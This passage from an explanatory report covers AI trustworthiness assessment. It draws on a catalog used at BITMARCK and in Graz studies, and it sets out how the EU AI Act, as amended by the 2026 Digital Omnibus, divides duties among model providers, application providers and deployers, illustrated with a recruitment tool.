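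The fairness result is also more doubtful than the overall verdict suggests. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men, and the largest gap between the three racial groups was 7.85 points. But accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. An overall average can hide low accuracy for one group, just as the weighted sum hid model A's poor data protection. The researchers still judged the fairness criteria to be met, because they could find no more training data for that age group and older people are not the installation's main audience. They added that other uses would require a solution first. In the job software, for example, this error rate for older applicants would be unacceptable.

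Neither study tests what the white paper added to the catalog, because the researchers did not have to choose a foundation model or test free text.

### The catalog at BITMARCK

The other case comes from BITMARCK, a company with over 1,900 employees that supplies software to more than 80% of Germany's statutory health insurers. Its AI projects range from predictive models to generative ones that help insurers' staff with routine work.

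In *Towards Trustworthy AI Engineering*, Helmer, Martens and colleagues (2024) described the beginning of the collaboration without naming the company. They reduced the catalog to 82 tasks and assigned these to the stages of a project, from the first idea to routine use. They also aimed to add as little work as possible. If a project missed its targets at the end of a stage, the company could stop it before spending more money.

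In February 2026, the project behind the white paper published a fuller account, *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026). It describes a guide for development teams with templates for four kinds of document. A short profile explains what the system does, diagrams show its architecture, and a datasheet records where data come from and how the system uses them. The fourth kind, the decision record, makes risk analysis part of daily work. At the start of each stage, a team answers questions about the risks relevant to that stage. In a fictional example, a team considers whether its system could disadvantage any group of people, rates the risk as medium, and decides to check the training data, the training process and the outputs for bias. The resulting tasks go on the team's ordinary to-do list.

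BITMARCK first tried the guide with one team, with close support from the people who wrote it, and then introduced it to others. Lisa Prepens, a data scientist, said the decision records were an enormous amount of work at first and their relevance to the project was not always clear. They became easier in the next stage because the team knew the method and could build on its earlier answers. Daniel Cebe, the product owner, called the records especially helpful.

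BITMARCK also learned that teams that leave the documents until the end of a stage may use them to justify decisions they have already made, since changing the system by then would be expensive. It recommends having someone from outside the team guide the discussions to keep them under control. Fink and colleagues also suggest that standard company-wide solutions could replace some of the decision records.

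Fink and colleagues conclude that the approach has already proved effective, but they offer little evidence for this. They don't report hours, costs or the number of defects the teams found. A BITMARCK employee co-wrote the chapter on the company, and its other authors include Mock and Poretschkin. The chapter also doesn't follow any application through to an assessment, so it can't show how the method works for an application built on a language model.

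### Whether the effort pays off

Mock and colleagues claim that a systematic approach can minimize the extra effort, and that the acceptance gained "more than compensated" for it. They add that foundation models make development cheaper, which frees resources for testing. They give no figures to support these claims.

The Graz researchers found the catalog slow to use, and the BITMARCK team found its own shortened version hard work at first. The work became easier with practice, and a company with many AI projects can reuse its templates and standard solutions. A small firm with a single application would have to learn the whole method for one product, so the claim that the effort is minimal is least convincing for such a firm.

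There is even less evidence about acceptance. For Mock and colleagues, acceptance means that customers and users will trust an assessed application more. Fink and colleagues discuss acceptance by development teams, meaning their willingness to use the guide, and do not report whether insurers bought more software or trusted it more. Testing the original claim would require comparing similar applications with and without an assessment, and recording both the hours spent and the customers' response. The Graz studies support a different reason for making the effort, namely that developers may find faults they would otherwise have missed.

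## Who answers for what, from the 2023 draft law to the rules of 2026

An application provider can carry out all six steps alone only if it also made the model. Otherwise, Mock and colleagues divide the work between the model provider and the application provider. The model provider documents the model, reduces the risks it would bring into any application, and supplies the information others need for their own checks. The application provider, which builds the application and offers it under its own name, has to show that the application is trustworthy for its purpose. Because the assessment covers the whole system, a weakness in the model also counts against the application.

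Mock and colleagues expect model providers to do their share only under outside pressure, because the providers have market power. A small software firm that rents access to a model has little to offer in return for details of the training data, and the provider may want to keep those details from competitors and copyright holders. Customers could jointly insist on better documentation, but a single customer that refuses to buy without it mostly hurts itself.

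Some companies have both sets of duties. In the white paper's interpretation of the draft EU AI Act, a company that offers its model to the public as a chatbot gives the model a purpose, and this "substantial modification" could turn the model into a high-risk application. The final Act has a similar result for a different reason. Its definitions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limit substantial modifications to unplanned changes in a system already on the market, which does not describe turning a model into a product well. But a company that sells a chatbot under its own name is the provider of that system, and also the model provider if it developed the model.

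Whether a general chatbot is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so containing a large model is not enough to make it high-risk. The intended purpose includes any use the provider describes in its instructions or advertising, so a company that advertises its chatbot for screening job applicants has given it a high-risk purpose.

The white paper says little about the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. An employer that buys a recruitment tool is a deployer and has lighter duties than the firm that built it. An employer that develops a tool for its own personnel department is both provider and deployer.

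A deployer can also become a provider later. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's official online text, lists three ways: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants could fall under the third. The chatbot's original provider would then have to supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which a sentence in the terms of use could do. In that case, the employer would have a provider's duties but no right to this help.

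### What the white paper expected and what became law

The white paper's legal chapter is based on the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, in particular Article 28b on foundation models. Mock and colleagues chose this draft because no other had detailed rules for such models, and negotiators were still working out the final wording. This was reasonable for the German edition of January 2024. Parliament had approved the final Act by the time the English edition came out in April, but the chapter still covered the old draft, supplemented by press releases and other summaries of the provisional agreement.

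The final Act calls roughly what the white paper means by a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic duties for these models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains both sets of duties. The table compares these rules with the white paper's expectations.

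| Subject | Expectation in the white paper | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Technical documentation, compliance with copyright law, a summary of the training data | Much the same, with exemptions from some documentation for open-source models |
| Models with systemic risk | Reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy; involve independent experts in testing | Evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
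| Documentation for application providers | Detailed enough to make conformity checks possible | Must explain capabilities and limitations and help application providers comply, subject to trade secrets |
| Registration | Entry in a public EU database | No such duty for models in general; providers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk within two weeks |
| Energy | Reports on energy efficiency | Energy consumption belongs in the documentation for authorities |
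| Codes of practice | Providers should follow them until standards exist | Voluntary; providers may show compliance by other adequate means |
| Start | 12 months after entry into force for models, two years for applications | 2 August 2025 for new models and 2 August 2027 for older ones; 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 for high-risk applications |

Most of the white paper's forecasts were good, but the law only partly adopts its division of labour. Article 28b would have required every provider of a foundation model to identify and reduce the model's risks. Mock and colleagues correctly expected the final Act to restrict this duty to the most powerful models. The provider of a less powerful model must therefore describe the model's limitations, but the Act gives it no general duty to reduce them, leaving that work to the application provider.

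The amount of computation used to train a model largely determines which rules apply. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

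Application providers get less information than the authorities do. The file for the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, must include the results of the model's evaluation. The Commission's list for application providers covers the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data, but not evaluation results. Providers may still need some of these results, since the documentation has to give them a good understanding of the model's limitations, but they have no explicit right to the full results.

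The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out measures that model providers can use to show that they meet these duties. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the law and has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

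### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

Many application providers fine-tune the models they use, so they need to know whether this also gives them a model provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it does if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission decides case by case but generally presumes a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

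Few companies will reach that level. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than 30 times the amount at which the Commission starts treating a model as general-purpose. Fine-tuning on a firm's collection of job applications would normally take a tiny fraction of this. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

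The one-third threshold for computing power is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of harm. It can miss fine-tuning that introduces discrimination, which may need very little computing power. The case-by-case test leaves room to deal with such a modification, although the Commission's FAQ mentions only the threshold. This gap matters more when a company publishes a modified model without building an application on it than it does for a recruitment tool, whose provider has to test the finished application for bias anyway.

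The guidelines are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The postponement of 2026 and the AI Office

The duties for high-risk applications were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

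Some applications will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start must meet them only once its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A firm that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays the same. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the foundation model counts as a significant design change. It probably does if the new model makes the tool behave differently, but authorities or courts will have to settle this.

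The Omnibus also changed who supervises applications. The AI Office, which already supervised general-purpose models, is now solely responsible for most applications built on such a model if the same company or corporate group developed both. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates this change to 2 August 2026. The exceptions include AI in regulated products, as well as systems provided by police forces, border authorities or banks. The Office can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines.

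If the same company makes a chatbot and its underlying model, one supervisor can examine both. If another firm builds the application, a national authority usually supervises it, while the AI Office still supervises the model. The national authority can ask the AI Office to request information about the model on its behalf.

### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

Suppose a firm uses another company's model to build a tool that filters and ranks job applications, and an employer buys the tool. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists this use as high-risk. If the firm launches the tool after 2 December 2027, the three parties have the following main duties.

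| Task | Model provider | Recruitment firm | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Describes the model's capabilities, limitations and training data | Records the tool's design, data, risks and test results | Keeps the tool's automatic logs for at least six months |
| Test | Evaluates the model if it has systemic risk | Tests accuracy, robustness, security and bias, and carries out the conformity assessment | Checks that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
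| Monitor | Tracks serious incidents if the model has systemic risk | Collects evidence from use and corrects faults | Assigns competent people to oversee the tool, reports problems and suspends use if it finds a serious risk |
| Disclose | Gives documentation to the firm and publishes a summary of the training content | Gives the employer instructions, including known limitations, and registers the tool in the EU database | Tells applicants that it uses the tool, and informs affected staff and their representatives |

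The firm normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. Of the stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor. The AI Assessment Catalog could help the firm organise its evidence, but nobody else has to check the result before the tool goes on sale.

The employer's duties complement the firm's because the employer sees the real applicants and makes the decisions. If the tool starts to rank qualified people unusually low, the employer may notice first. An applicant rejected on the basis of the tool's output can also ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. National law may give workers further rights.

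If the model provider withholds information, the firm can invoke Article 53 of the Act, as it already can for models that came onto the market after 2 August 2025. Application providers can also complain to the AI Office about a model provider. But trade secrets limit what the firm can demand, and an open-source model without systemic risk may come with no such documentation.

From December 2027, the firm will also be able to use Article 25 to put pressure on its suppliers. The article requires the provider of a high-risk application and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Since the Omnibus, this provision has expressly covered suppliers of AI models, and authorities will be able to fine companies that breach it. It also covers general-purpose models under open-source licences, although a written agreement is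 hard to imagine when anyone can download the model without contacting its developer. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which would help small firms that can't negotiate their own.

A complaint or a fine may come too late for a product launch. In the meantime, the firm can test the tool's behaviour on its own data without access to the model's internals. If an important gap remains, it has to restrict the tool, switch to another model or delay the launch. The firm still has to meet its own duties even if the model provider did not answer.

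Changes to the model are harder to deal with. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that the one-third threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose later changes remain part of the same model's lifecycle. Article 53 requires the model provider to keep the documentation up to date but does not mention advance notice to customers. The firm should therefore negotiate a fixed model version, a notice period and continued access to the old version while it repeats its tests.

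The firm can also prepare for updates by stating in its conformity assessment which kinds of model update it expects and which tests a new version must pass before use. A change is a substantial modification only if the assessment did not foresee it and it affects the tool's compliance or intended purpose. This approach works only if the firm controls when the new version goes live. If the model provider replaces the model without telling anyone, the employer may be using an untested tool, and strange rankings may be the first sign of the change.
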